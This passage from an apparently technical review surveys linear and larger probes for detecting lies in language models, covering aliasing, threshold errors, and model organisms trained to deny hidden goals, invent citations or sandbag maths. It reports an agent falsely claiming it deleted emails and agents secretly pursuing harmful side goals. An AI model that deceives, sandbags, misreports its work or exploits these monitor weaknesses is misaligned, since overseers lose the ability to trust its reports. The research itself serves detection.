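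A probe can look nearly perfect on a transfer test when the new examples resemble the training ones, yet do much worse on examples that differ more. Bajwa and Poesio trained five probes, three of which reached an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out facts. Four of the five scored above 0.95 on a set of 54 examples in which, as in training, the honest and deceptive versions have identical replies and differ only in the system prompt. But on 742 role-play examples, where the prompt stays the same and the reply differs, the best probe scored only 0.706. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reached 0.964 on this set. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the difference arises because Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used a larger model, though they did not run their own pipeline on one.

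The choice of tokens also mattered in their experiment. On the two transfer sets combined, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.722 when it averaged over the reply and 0.571 when it used only the last token.

### The wording of the instructions

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the instructions, facts, token rule and layer. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer for 2.7%, the facts for 2.5% and the token rule for 0.6%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, and they tried only three layers of Gemma. Even so, testing several instruction pairs is probably more useful than reusing one from an earlier paper and concentrating on the choice of layer.

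One of their ten test sets contains lies that a model tells under pressure about facts it knows. On that set, the default pair, which contrasts an honest person with a deceptive one, had an AUROC of 0.374, worse than guessing. A pair written to contrast honesty with giving in to pressure reached 0.697. Across all ten sets, the average rose from 0.689 with the default pair to 0.797 with the best pair for each set. The 0.797 average is optimistic because the researchers used the test results to choose those pairs. When they instead chose a single pair using separate examples, it averaged 0.721.

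When Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on examples from the test sets themselves, AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets, so the low scores did not mean that the activations lacked the information. These probes may have relied on quirks of each set, which makes them better evidence that the classes can be decoded than that the model represents deception as such.

In one case, a prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software faults before two crashes. The model answered truthfully, and the default probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. If so, the probe measures departure from the expected answer, which in most training data is the true one.

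### When the truth is also the expected answer

Jayabahu built a game to separate the two. The system prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for the bit's value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the prompt defines which letter stands for which value. This assignment is redrawn for each trial, so a probe can't succeed by learning a fixed meaning for each letter.

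| Trial | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

If a researcher trains a truth probe only on the ally trials, where the model is honest, the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical in every example. Training a probe to detect the prescribed answer would use the same activations and labels, and so produce the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Neither the training data nor a test on more ally trials can show which of the two the probe measures.

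A probe that ranks ally trials perfectly can rank rival trials either perfectly or exactly backwards. Let t be the true bit and p the prescribed answer, and suppose the activations hold both along separate directions. The probe's score is a·t + b·p for some weights a and b. On ally trials p = t, so the score is (a + b)t and depends only on the sum of the weights. On rival trials p = 1 − t, so the score is b + (a − b)t, and the ranking depends on which weight is larger. With a = 3 and b = 1, ally trials score 0 when t = 0 and 4 when t = 1, while rival trials score 1 and 3, so the probe ranks both correctly. With a = 1 and b = 3, the ally scores are the same, but rival trials score 3 when t = 0 and 1 when t = 1, so their ranking is reversed.

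On rival trials, the probe's AUROC for the true bit and its AUROC for the prescribed answer always sum to one. To see why, pair each rival trial whose true bit is 1 with each one whose true bit is 0. Let W be the number of pairs in which the trial with bit 1 has the higher score, L the number in which it has the lower score, and T the number of ties, which count as half. A truth detector is right in the W pairs. A detector of the prescribed answer is right in the L pairs, because the prescribed answer is 1 exactly when the true bit is 0. So

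AUROC for truth = (W + T/2) / (W + L + T)

AUROC for prescribed answer = (L + T/2) / (W + L + T)

and the two add up to (W + L + T) / (W + L + T) = 1. A truth AUROC of 0.006 is therefore the same finding as an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards for telling allies the truth and lying to rivals. The model lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. A final-layer probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 over three training runs. A probe fitted on both ally and rival trials, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same held-out activations.

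| Model | Source of the behaviour towards rivals | Fitted on allies | Fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Reward training | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward training | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Reward training | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instruction to deceive | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction to deceive | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward training, but it gives rivals a constant answer | 0.815 | 1.000 |
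| Mistral-7B | Reward training, but it gives rivals a constant answer | 0.969 | 1.000 |

An assessor with only the ally-fitted probe might conclude that reward training had taught Gemma to hide the truth or to stop representing it. The probe fitted on both kinds of trial shows that the true bit is present in the final layer. That probe must also have used more than the prescribed answer and the speaker's role, because the true bit is the exclusive-or of those two, which a weighted sum of them can't give.

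The last two rows show that aliasing can invert the result but doesn't always do so. The result also depends on the layer. In the reward-trained Gemma, the ally-fitted probe ranked rival trials correctly in the earlier layers and inverted the ranking only in the later ones, as the model got closer to producing its answer.

The prompt states the bit, so the successful probe may be reading a retained copy of the input, and calling that the model's belief would be a stretch. Jayabahu partly addressed this problem with a version in which the model has to compare the lengths of two queues to work out the bit. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive, a probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, while a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was not just reading a copied token. But no model lied reliably in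 this version, so it doesn't reproduce the main result.

Mixed fitting also used more data, about 700 examples compared with 350, and Jayabahu ran no comparison with equal numbers, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The experiment shows that the bit can be decoded, but not that the model uses it. Copying the method also requires labelled examples of the model deceiving, which may not exist if nobody has caught it doing so.

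The game does not explain every low score. In the instruction-pair design, the label is the instruction, and the same true statements appear under both instructions, so the labels do not coincide as they do on ally trials. Jayabahu finds that a score below chance is not enough to show that a model has lost or hidden the truth, but does not claim that aliasing caused the 0.374 that Natarajan and colleagues reported.

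### Refitted and frozen probes

Assessors often want to compare a model across conditions, such as before and after training or under two system prompts. They can refit the probe in each condition or train it once and freeze its weights. If they refit it, a change in AUROC may come from the model's activations or from the new probe.

Jayabahu wrote 15 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals and gave each to Llama-3.1-8B without changing the model's weights. When he refitted a probe on ally trials for each version, its AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, so some wordings appeared to invert the model's representation of the truth. When he instead trained one probe under a reference wording and applied it unchanged to the other 14, its AUROC ranged from 0.875 to 1.000, and no wording produced an inversion.

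The gap between the two probes was largest for one wording. Both were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials with that wording, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. The model's behaviour doesn't explain such large differences in AUROC. Under two of the wordings, it lied to rivals about 80% of the time, yet the refitted probes had AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.080.

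A frozen probe can fail when the information has only moved to a different direction. When Jayabahu applied probes trained on stated bits to bits that Gemma had to infer, AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Reporting only one score leaves open whether the model changed, because the frozen probe tests whether the old direction still works, while refitting tests whether a probe trained on new examples can find the information.

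### A role-play test of eight earlier probes

The confusion between truth and the expected answer also appears in probes that other teams built for real use. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a wizard. All eight are linear and differ mainly in their training data, but also in layer, tokens and fitting method.

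The researchers collected answers to 1,486 factual questions from three models. Each model answered once truthfully as a helpful assistant and once falsely in character. In the easier test, each answer stays with the prompt that produced it, so a probe can succeed just by detecting the system prompt. In the harder test, both answers appear under the character's prompt, so the probe has to distinguish the true answer from the false one.

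A further test checks whether a probe tracks truth or obedience to instructions. The prompt asks for 7 + 6 and requires the answer in square brackets. The probe has to rate (13), which is true but breaks the rule, as more honest than [11], which is false but follows it. Other examples require round brackets, so the probe cannot rely on the type of bracket. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. The eight earlier probes take up nine rows because the researchers also adapted one of them to a chat format.

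| Training contrast | Own prompts | Character's prompt for both | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| True and false statements, chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions, same facts | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions, same facts | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
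| Model's answer when asked whether it lied | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Yes and no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| Yes and no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The row with honest and dishonest instructions is the main Goldowsky-Dill design. That probe looks like a good detector in the easier test but scores slightly below chance in the harder one. The probe trained on the model's answer to whether it had lied drops from 0.901 in the easier test to 0.328 in the harder one, where it usually rates the true answer as more deceptive. Inserting answers that the model would not have written under that prompt does not explain the failures, because this probe scored 0.991 when the researchers put both answers under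 the ordinary assistant prompt.

The obedience test suggests a better explanation, which is that the earlier probes learned compliance. In most training data for lie detectors, the honest answer is also the one that complies with what the model should do. Every earlier probe scored below chance on the test except the one trained on "Are you being deceptive?", whose designers had reversed its direction because it worked better that way.

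von Klinski and colleagues tested this by adding examples that break the link. A system prompt orders the model to answer "No" to everything, for instance, and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" is then true and disobedient. Adding such examples to the chat-format statements raised the AUROC under the character's prompt from 0.885 to 0.975, even without any new subject matter. The idea is the same as Jayabahu's mixed fitting, and here it helped on role-play unlike the added examples. The perfect score on obedience is less impressive, since the researchers designed the training data to produce it.

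The choice of token can matter as much as the choice of data. For the plain-text statements, moving the probe from the last token of the statement to the marker that ends the model's turn raised the AUROC in the easier test from 0.628 to 0.900.

Compliance can't explain all the failures. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe trained on whether the model had lied scored 0.990 on obedience but 0.171 under the character's prompt. Results for a single recipe also varied widely between models. The probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt scored 0.032 on obedience in Llama, 0.989 in Gemma 3 27B and 0.355 in Gemma 4. Even the new probe fell to 0.693 for the wizard in Gemma 3. An assessor can't assume that a recipe validated on one model will measure the same thing in another.

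People can also disagree about what counts as an error. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says as a default assistant. Someone who thinks an actor's lines aren't lies might not want an alarm when a model playing a flat-earther makes false claims. The definition suits a developer who wants to protect users from falsehoods, whatever the reason for them. But even someone who rejects it should worry about a probe that ranks [11] above (13), because that comparison involves no character.

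### The threshold

All the comparisons so far use AUROC, which leaves out the threshold that a working monitor needs.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The probe's score for a reply is the average of its token scores, so the threshold should be the average that 1% of harmless replies exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the harmless replies and used the score that 1% of tokens exceeded. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, detection on the role-play set fell from 96% to 73.2%, although the probe's ranking of the replies did not change.

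The drop in detection means the correction raised the threshold. Differences in reply length could cause this. Suppose there are 95 long harmless replies of 200 tokens, with every token scoring 0.1, and five short ones of 10 tokens, with every token scoring 0.9. The short replies supply only 50 of the 19,050 tokens, or 0.3%, so the pooled method sets the threshold just above 0.1. All five short replies then trigger false alarms, a rate of 5%. To keep the rate within 1%, the threshold has to be above 0.9, which would miss a lie scoring 0.5 that the pooled method catches.

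A badly placed threshold can also make a probe look useless. On models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to conceal something, a probe of this type had a median balanced accuracy of 0.52, close to chance, but an AUROC of 0.75.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows how steeply detection can change within a narrow range of thresholds. The researchers gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as returning a purchase or clearing an inbox, and pressured them with conflicting orders, broken tools or usage limits. A language model then compared each agent's report with the record of what it had done. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro deleted no emails but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread.

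The researchers trained a linear probe to detect such false claims and tested it on 332 runs by Gemini models, 37 of which contained one. Its AUROC was 0.979.

| False-positive rate used to set the threshold | Runs with a false claim that the probe caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (18.9%) |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) |

The same probe misses four in five of the deceptive runs or none of them, depending on the tolerance for false alarms. The high AUROC is compatible with both results because false-positive rates from 0% to 2% make up only a fiftieth of the area that AUROC measures. A detector that caught nothing in that range and everything beyond it would have an AUROC of 0.98. But a monitor that handles heavy traffic may have to work in that range. If 100 of 100,000 replies are lies, even a 1% false-positive rate produces 999 false alarms.

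With 37 positive cases, each run changes the detection rate by 2.7 percentage points, so the rates are rough. Zhang and colleagues also set the false-positive rate per turn of the conversation but counted detections per run. Runs averaged 16 turns, so the share of honest runs with at least one false alarm could be much higher than 2%. If the AUROC compares whole runs, it puts an upper limit on that share. At the 2% threshold, the probe missed 16 deceptive runs, and each of them scored below every honest run that triggered an alarm. If f is the share of honest runs that did so, at least (16/37)f of all pairs of one deceptive and one honest run are in the wrong order. An AUROC of 0.979 allows only 2.1% of pairs to be in the wrong order, so f is at most about 4.9%.

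Zhang and colleagues fed the transcripts to another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations rather than those of the agents that made the false claims. Its activations could reflect the contradiction between a tool's output and the agent's report because both are in the text. The result supports using such a probe to audit transcripts, but it is not evidence about what Gemini represented when it made a false claim.

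Even a correctly calculated threshold may not carry over to new data, as with the probes for harmful requests mentioned earlier. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns of the same problem in detectors for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Conversations with real users can differ enough from curated instructions to change a detector's false-positive rate substantially. Cooney and colleagues calibrated their probes on replies to Alpaca, a dataset of such instructions. A developer who wants a 1% false-positive rate in a deployed chatbot would have to set the threshold on a sample of that chatbot's own harmless conversations.

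## Larger probes: new information or a better fit

Most of the deception probes described so far take a weighted sum of activations from a single layer. A larger probe might detect lies that they miss. Adding capacity lets a probe compute more complicated functions of the same activations, as a small neural network does, while widening its span gives it activations from more layers or tokens. A gain from capacity suggests that the original activations held the information in a form that a weighted sum can't extract, but a gain from span may only mean that the information was in layers or tokens the smaller probe didn't use.

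*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compares four probes that differ in both respects. All four use the same six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. The parameter counts below are for Qwen3.6-27B, an open model whose activation vectors have 5,120 numbers.

| Probe | What it computes | Tokens | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | A weighted sum per layer, then the average of the six scores | Last token | 30,726 |
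| Neural ensemble | A small network per layer, then the average of the six scores | Last token | 7,867,398 |
| Covariance probe | How compressed activations vary together across tokens | Final user and assistant turn | 3,965,313 |
| Axial probe | A small transformer over all layers and tokens | Final user and assistant turn | 7,610,113 |

The neural ensemble has far more capacity than the linear ensemble but the same span. The axial probe has a wider span than the neural ensemble and slightly fewer parameters, so if the axial probe performs better, a larger parameter count can't be the reason.

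The axial probe starts from a grid of activation vectors, with a column for each token and a row for each of the six layers. It compresses each vector to 256 numbers, adds a learned marker for the layer, and then applies four identical blocks. In each block, every cell first updates its numbers through attention, the operation language models use to pass information between tokens. The update uses a weighted average of information from the same layer at earlier tokens, with weights that depend on the cells' contents. A small neural network processes the result, and the cell then does the same across the layers at its own token. An extra row, which holds no activations of its own, gathers information from the other rows, and the probe's score is a weighted sum of that row's numbers at the last token.

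The name refers to attending along one axis of the grid at a time, which saves computation. With 100 tokens and six layers, comparing every cell with every other would take 600² = 360,000 comparisons per block. Attending along the tokens and then along the layers takes 6 × 100² + 100 × 6² = 63,600.

### From 0.75 to 0.94 on trained lies

Cooney and colleagues wanted to test detectors on lies that came from training, not from an instruction in the prompt. They built 13 model organisms, which are models trained to have a known property so that researchers can check tests against it. There were seven types, including one that assumes every user is a woman, one that invents citations about AI safety, and one that gives wrong answers to maths questions in English. All 13 models deny their behaviour when asked.

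To make each organism, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour and collected a base model's responses to about 2,000 questions under that prompt. Another model tidied up the responses, and the researchers then fine-tuned the base model on them without the prompt. They tested three detectors that don't depend on reading the model's reasoning. The first was the Goldowsky-Dill design. The second, their own "Did-You-Lie" probe, appends a question asking whether the last message was a lie and uses the activations at the yes-or-no answer. The third asks the model 50 unrelated questions and classifies the output probabilities of yes and no.

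| Detector | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill design | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

These figures are medians. The detectors seem to have failed for different reasons. When the researchers used the original system prompts for the two gender organisms instead of fine-tuning, the Goldowsky-Dill probe and the unrelated questions still did badly, so these two methods probably don't suit this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its fall. Cooney and colleagues concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

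Later in 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the axial probe on seven of these organisms, one of each type, and reached a median AUROC of 0.94. They had trained it on FIBS, a set of 163,016 transcripts in which the text or common knowledge nearly always shows whether a statement is false. For example, an assistant might contradict the result of a tool it has just used, or give a wrong answer and then call it accurate. When an organism denies having a hidden goal, nothing in the conversation shows whether the denial is false, so the probe had to generalise to falsehoods that a reader could not detect from the transcript.

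### Where the gain came from

The two teams' probes differed in several ways besides size. Cooney and colleagues trained theirs on lies about which country a city is in, while Hollinsworth and colleagues used 28 varied families of transcripts. The Did-You-Lie probe uses the answer to an added question, while the axial probe in this comparison used the denial itself. The questions and the honest answers used for comparison also differed, and the earlier results average over two base models instead of one.

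To estimate how much the probe's design contributed, Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested linear probes on the same denials. These probes were trained on FIBS, and each used one layer and one token.

| Probe | Four AuditBench organisms | Two gender organisms | Maths sandbagger | Median of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did-You-Lie | about 0.74 | about 0.83 | about 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Single-layer linear, four deeper layers | 0.72 to 0.80 | 0.81 to 0.92 | 0.60 to 0.79 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
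| Axial | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

(AuditBench is the earlier collection of hidden behaviours from which Cooney and colleagues adapted four organisms.)

How much of the gap the axial design explains depends on the layer chosen for the linear probe. At the best of the four deeper layers, the design accounts for 0.09 of the 0.19 gap in medians, and everything else accounts for at most about 0.11 (the figures don't sum exactly because of rounding). At the worst layer, the design accounts for the whole gap. The best-layer result overstates the linear probe's performance because the researchers chose that layer using the test data. Changing the source of the questions made little difference, with medians of 0.93 and 0.95, but the researchers did not separate the effects of training data and reading position.

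This comparison also changes capacity and span together. Capacity alone seems an unlikely explanation, because Cooney and colleagues had already allowed a two-layer neural network when searching for the best version of their probe. More varied data isn't always enough either. When Cooney and colleagues retrained the Goldowsky-Dill probe on the more varied instructions from Natarajan and colleagues, its median balanced accuracy across models fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

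A second test by Hollinsworth and colleagues makes the design look much less important. The 0.94 came from inputs that still contained the organism's private reasoning, and both teams had kept only lies in which that reasoning revealed the hidden goal. A wide probe could have detected the contradiction between the reasoning and the denial. In the second test, the researchers removed the reasoning and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" They ran the probe once with the reply "Yes" and once with "No", and took the difference between the scores, which cancels any bias the conversation adds to both. They also added an eighth organism, which secretly promotes a fictional company called Bird Labs.

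| Organism | Linear ensemble | Axial probe | Model's own yes/no scores | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Flattery of Anthropic researchers | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Invented citations | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Self-promotion | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Maths sandbagger | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Assumes the user is female | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
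| Assumes the user is male | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Bird Labs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

The linear ensemble's median is within 0.01 of the axial probe's, with about 0.4% as many parameters. The neural ensemble's median is 0.89, so extra capacity at the same tokens and layers did not improve performance. The better explanation for the results from Cooney and colleagues is that the linear probes had the wrong training data, layer or reading position, although those results alone might suggest that fine-tuning had hidden the lies from linear probes.

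A wider span does help in other settings. In SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated office tasks, agents carry out a user's request while secretly pursuing another goal, such as sending $5,000 to a stranger's account. On Kimi K3, a very large open model, the linear ensemble detected harmful steps with an AUROC of 0.89 and the neural ensemble with 0.94. The axial and covariance probes both reached 0.98. The covariance probe has half as many parameters as the neural ensemble on this model, so its advantage probably comes from its wider span. On the other larger models, the AUROCs of all four probes were within 0.05 of one another.

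Wide probes can also fail badly. In another test, researchers used a hint to pressure models to change their answers to multiple-choice questions, and set thresholds meant to flag 5% of honest answers. On the larger models, the axial probe caught 53% to 97% of the lies and flagged no more than 7% of the honest answers. With the reasoning removed, neither ensemble caught more than 42% of the lies on any model. But on the two models with the fewest active parameters, the axial and covariance probes flagged 20% to 97% of the honest answers.

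### The model's own yes and no

The column for the model's own scores doesn't use a probe. The researchers asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and subtracted the log probability of "Yes" from that of "No". The median AUROC over the eight organisms was 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the axial probe. At a 2% false-positive rate, the model's own scores caught a median of 39% of lies, and the probe caught 40%.

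Like the small Qwen model that answered YES to every logic question, a model can deny something in words while the scores behind its answer remain informative. The probe's success on these model organisms is therefore weak evidence that they hold knowledge that fails to reach the output, since a simpler readout could have recovered most of what the probe decoded.

The two methods still differ in what they catch. At the 2% rate, the probe caught 42% of the lies from the organism that flatters Anthropic researchers, and the model's own scores caught 7%. For the organism that assumes the user is female, the probe caught 48% and the model's own scores caught 74%. On sabotage, for each of the three largest models, the best of the four probes caught more harmful steps than the model's own scores did at a 1% false-positive rate. Picking the best of four after seeing the results favours the probes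 somewhat.

A probe might also do well by recognising the topics an organism was trained on, without detecting anything about truth. The Bird Labs organism allows a partial check. When a line in the system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer, the organism steers its answers about graphics chips towards Bird Labs and denies doing so. When the line identifies the user as being on the free tier, the organism behaves normally, so the same denial is true. On questions about graphics chips, it recommended the company in 158 of 159 enterprise cases and none of the 159 free-tier cases.

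The axial probe separated the enterprise denials from honest answers about other goals with an AUROC of 0.997. For the free-tier denials, the AUROC fell to 0.745, and at the threshold that caught 94% of the lies, the probe flagged only 2% of them. Topic recognition can't explain that difference, because both sets of denials are about the same topic. But the model has no hidden goal to deny on the free tier, and 0.745 is well above chance (0.5), so the topic or the trained style of denial may explain part of the score.

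### The maths sandbagger: blind probe or absent belief?

The axial probe's AUROC on the maths sandbagger was only 0.63. The probe may have failed to detect a lie, or the model may not believe that it underperforms, in which case its denial isn't a lie and the probe shouldn't flag it.

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of earlier model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to lie about. A model can learn to deny something as a reflex, without holding the belief. For their own organisms, they discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief, then tested whether the belief affected new tasks. For instance, they asked the gender organisms to translate first-person sentences into French, where some endings depend on the speaker's gender. The organisms built on Qwen3.6-27B behaved as if the user had the trained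 gender in 78% of such tests. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths sandbaggers reasoned about underperforming.

Cooney and colleagues point out that this kind of verification is circular. To prove that a model is lying, a researcher must first detect its belief in some other way, so the test set contains only lies that somebody can already detect. The test set also favours detectors that use the same evidence the researchers used. A language model that read the organisms' reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected lies that showed up in the reasoning.

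Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the maths sandbagger may not have believed in its hidden goal when they asked about it. They first note that, in its reasoning, it tends to say that it was trained to underperform, whereas other organisms state their knowledge directly. They then tried an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations without seeing the text. The oracle also did worst on this organism, with an AUROC of 0.80, and caught only 6% of its lies at a 2% false-positive rate. Finally, they put an example of the behaviour into the conversation before asking about it. The model answered a maths question badly and then denied underperforming, and the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

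That last result is less decisive than it looks. The example puts evidence of the falsehood into the conversation, which turns the denial into the kind of lie the probe was trained on. AUROC rose for all eight organisms, including those on which the probe already worked. In the honest cases, the earlier turn came from another organism's topic and so contained no deliberately bad maths. The probe may therefore have reacted partly to the bad answer. A better control would keep the bad maths answer and then ask about a goal the model doesn't have. If the probe flagged those honest denials too, the rise to 0.93 would be weak evidence about belief.

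There is also some evidence that the probe missed available information. The oracle beat it by 0.17 on the same denials (95% interval 0.11 to 0.25), and the model's own yes and no scores beat it by 0.09. The oracle uses all 64 layers and every token, so the information may be in layers or tokens the probe doesn't read. But separating the two groups isn't proof that the model believes anything, because the groups also differ in topic. The probe's 0.63 should not count as a clear failure of the probe or as evidence that the belief was absent.

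### Checking whether a gain comes from the probe

A large probe can learn a task from its training labels even if the activations contain little more than the identity of the input. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to label parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word a random, fixed part of speech, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appears. No rule of grammar predicts these labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

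| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network gained 0.1 points on the real task but 21.6 on the one with random labels, so its extra capacity mostly went into memorising. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer, which helps the probe predict both real and random labels.

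The control has to match the shortcut a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which internal states from a chain of reasoning will help a model recover the right answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One of the control tasks therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC exceeded the control's by 0.284 on average for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5-7B. For a deception probe, a researcher could give each scenario a random label and test the probe on new transcripts from the same scenarios. A high score would show that the probe can recognise scenarios and memorise their labels.

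Low selectivity doesn't prove that a probe learned the task without help from the representations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, although other tests had suggested that it added little of its own. The paper's explanation is that representations may still help with the control task even when the labels are random.

Description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has only the activations, offers another check, and it doesn't require anyone to choose the right probe size. In one version from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block, of t₁ labels, goes without any prediction, at log₂K bits per label for K possible labels. Sender and receiver then train the same probe on everything sent so far and use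 it to compress the next block. If pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to all the correct labels in the next one, the total cost is

L = t₁ log₂K − Σ log₂pᵢ

A probe that finds a simple pattern early needs few bits to send the later blocks of labels. A probe that has to memorise reaches high accuracy only after many bad predictions, which add bits to the total. On ELMo's two lowest layers, real and random labels differed much more than accuracy suggested. On the lowest layer, a neural probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), so its selectivity was negative, but the random labels took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones 173. On the next layer, accuracy was 91.9% on random labels and 97.5% on real ones, but the random labels took more than five times as many bits (515 kilobits against 96).

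### Gains with no information behind them

Even a control that shuffles the new features can mislead. Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested this on image classifiers in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*. Researchers sometimes use a classifier's confidence to predict whether it is right, then add measurements of its internal routing, meaning how it weights or selects its components for each image. If the prediction improves, they may infer that the routing contains information about errors that the output lacks. The argument that language models have hidden knowledge takes the same form.

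Liang and colleagues tested this inference on data where it had to be false. They kept the real images, confidences and routing measurements, but replaced the record of which answers were right with random draws that depended only on confidence, so routing could add no information beyond confidence. A neural probe still showed a gain from routing in 308 of 600 tests, and a linear probe in none. Both versions of the neural probe had the same width, so matching their size did not prevent the false gains.

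The cause was that the software kept the version of each probe with the best accuracy on validation data, while the researchers compared probes by log loss, which also depends on how well the probabilities fit. On average, the software kept the confidence-only probe from the 18th pass through the data, but its log loss would have been lowest around the 56th. Routing appeared to help largely because this baseline was undertrained. When the researchers selected versions from the same training runs by log loss, false gains fell from 50 of 120 tests to none. In a second implementation, replacing the routing measurements with random noise produced 80 false gains in 120 tests, and selecting by log loss eliminated these too. Hollinsworth and colleagues selected their linear and neural ensembles by validation loss, so this fault shouldn't affect those ensembles.

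The repaired test had the opposite weakness of missing real signals. When Liang and colleagues planted a small signal of about 0.005 nats, the test missed it in all 20 trials in each of two settings. A conditional permutation test found the same signal in 11 of 20 trials in one setting and 10 of 20 in the other. This test reassigns the routing measurements among images in ways that remain plausible given their outputs, refits the probe for each of 79 reassignments, and checks whether the probe does unusually well with the real assignment. It relies on an estimate of how routing depends on the outputs, so a poor estimate could create false positives.

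Linear probes can also show misleading gains. Liang and colleagues give an example in which the output O is −1, 0 or 1 and the chance of being right depends on O². Adding O² as a feature improves a linear probe, even though O² contains no information beyond what is in O. The extra feature supplies computation that the probe lacked, as with the exclusive-or of two stored bits. The linear probe showed no false gains in the audit because the artificial labels had a form it could already fit.

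### Which lies need a nonlinear probe?

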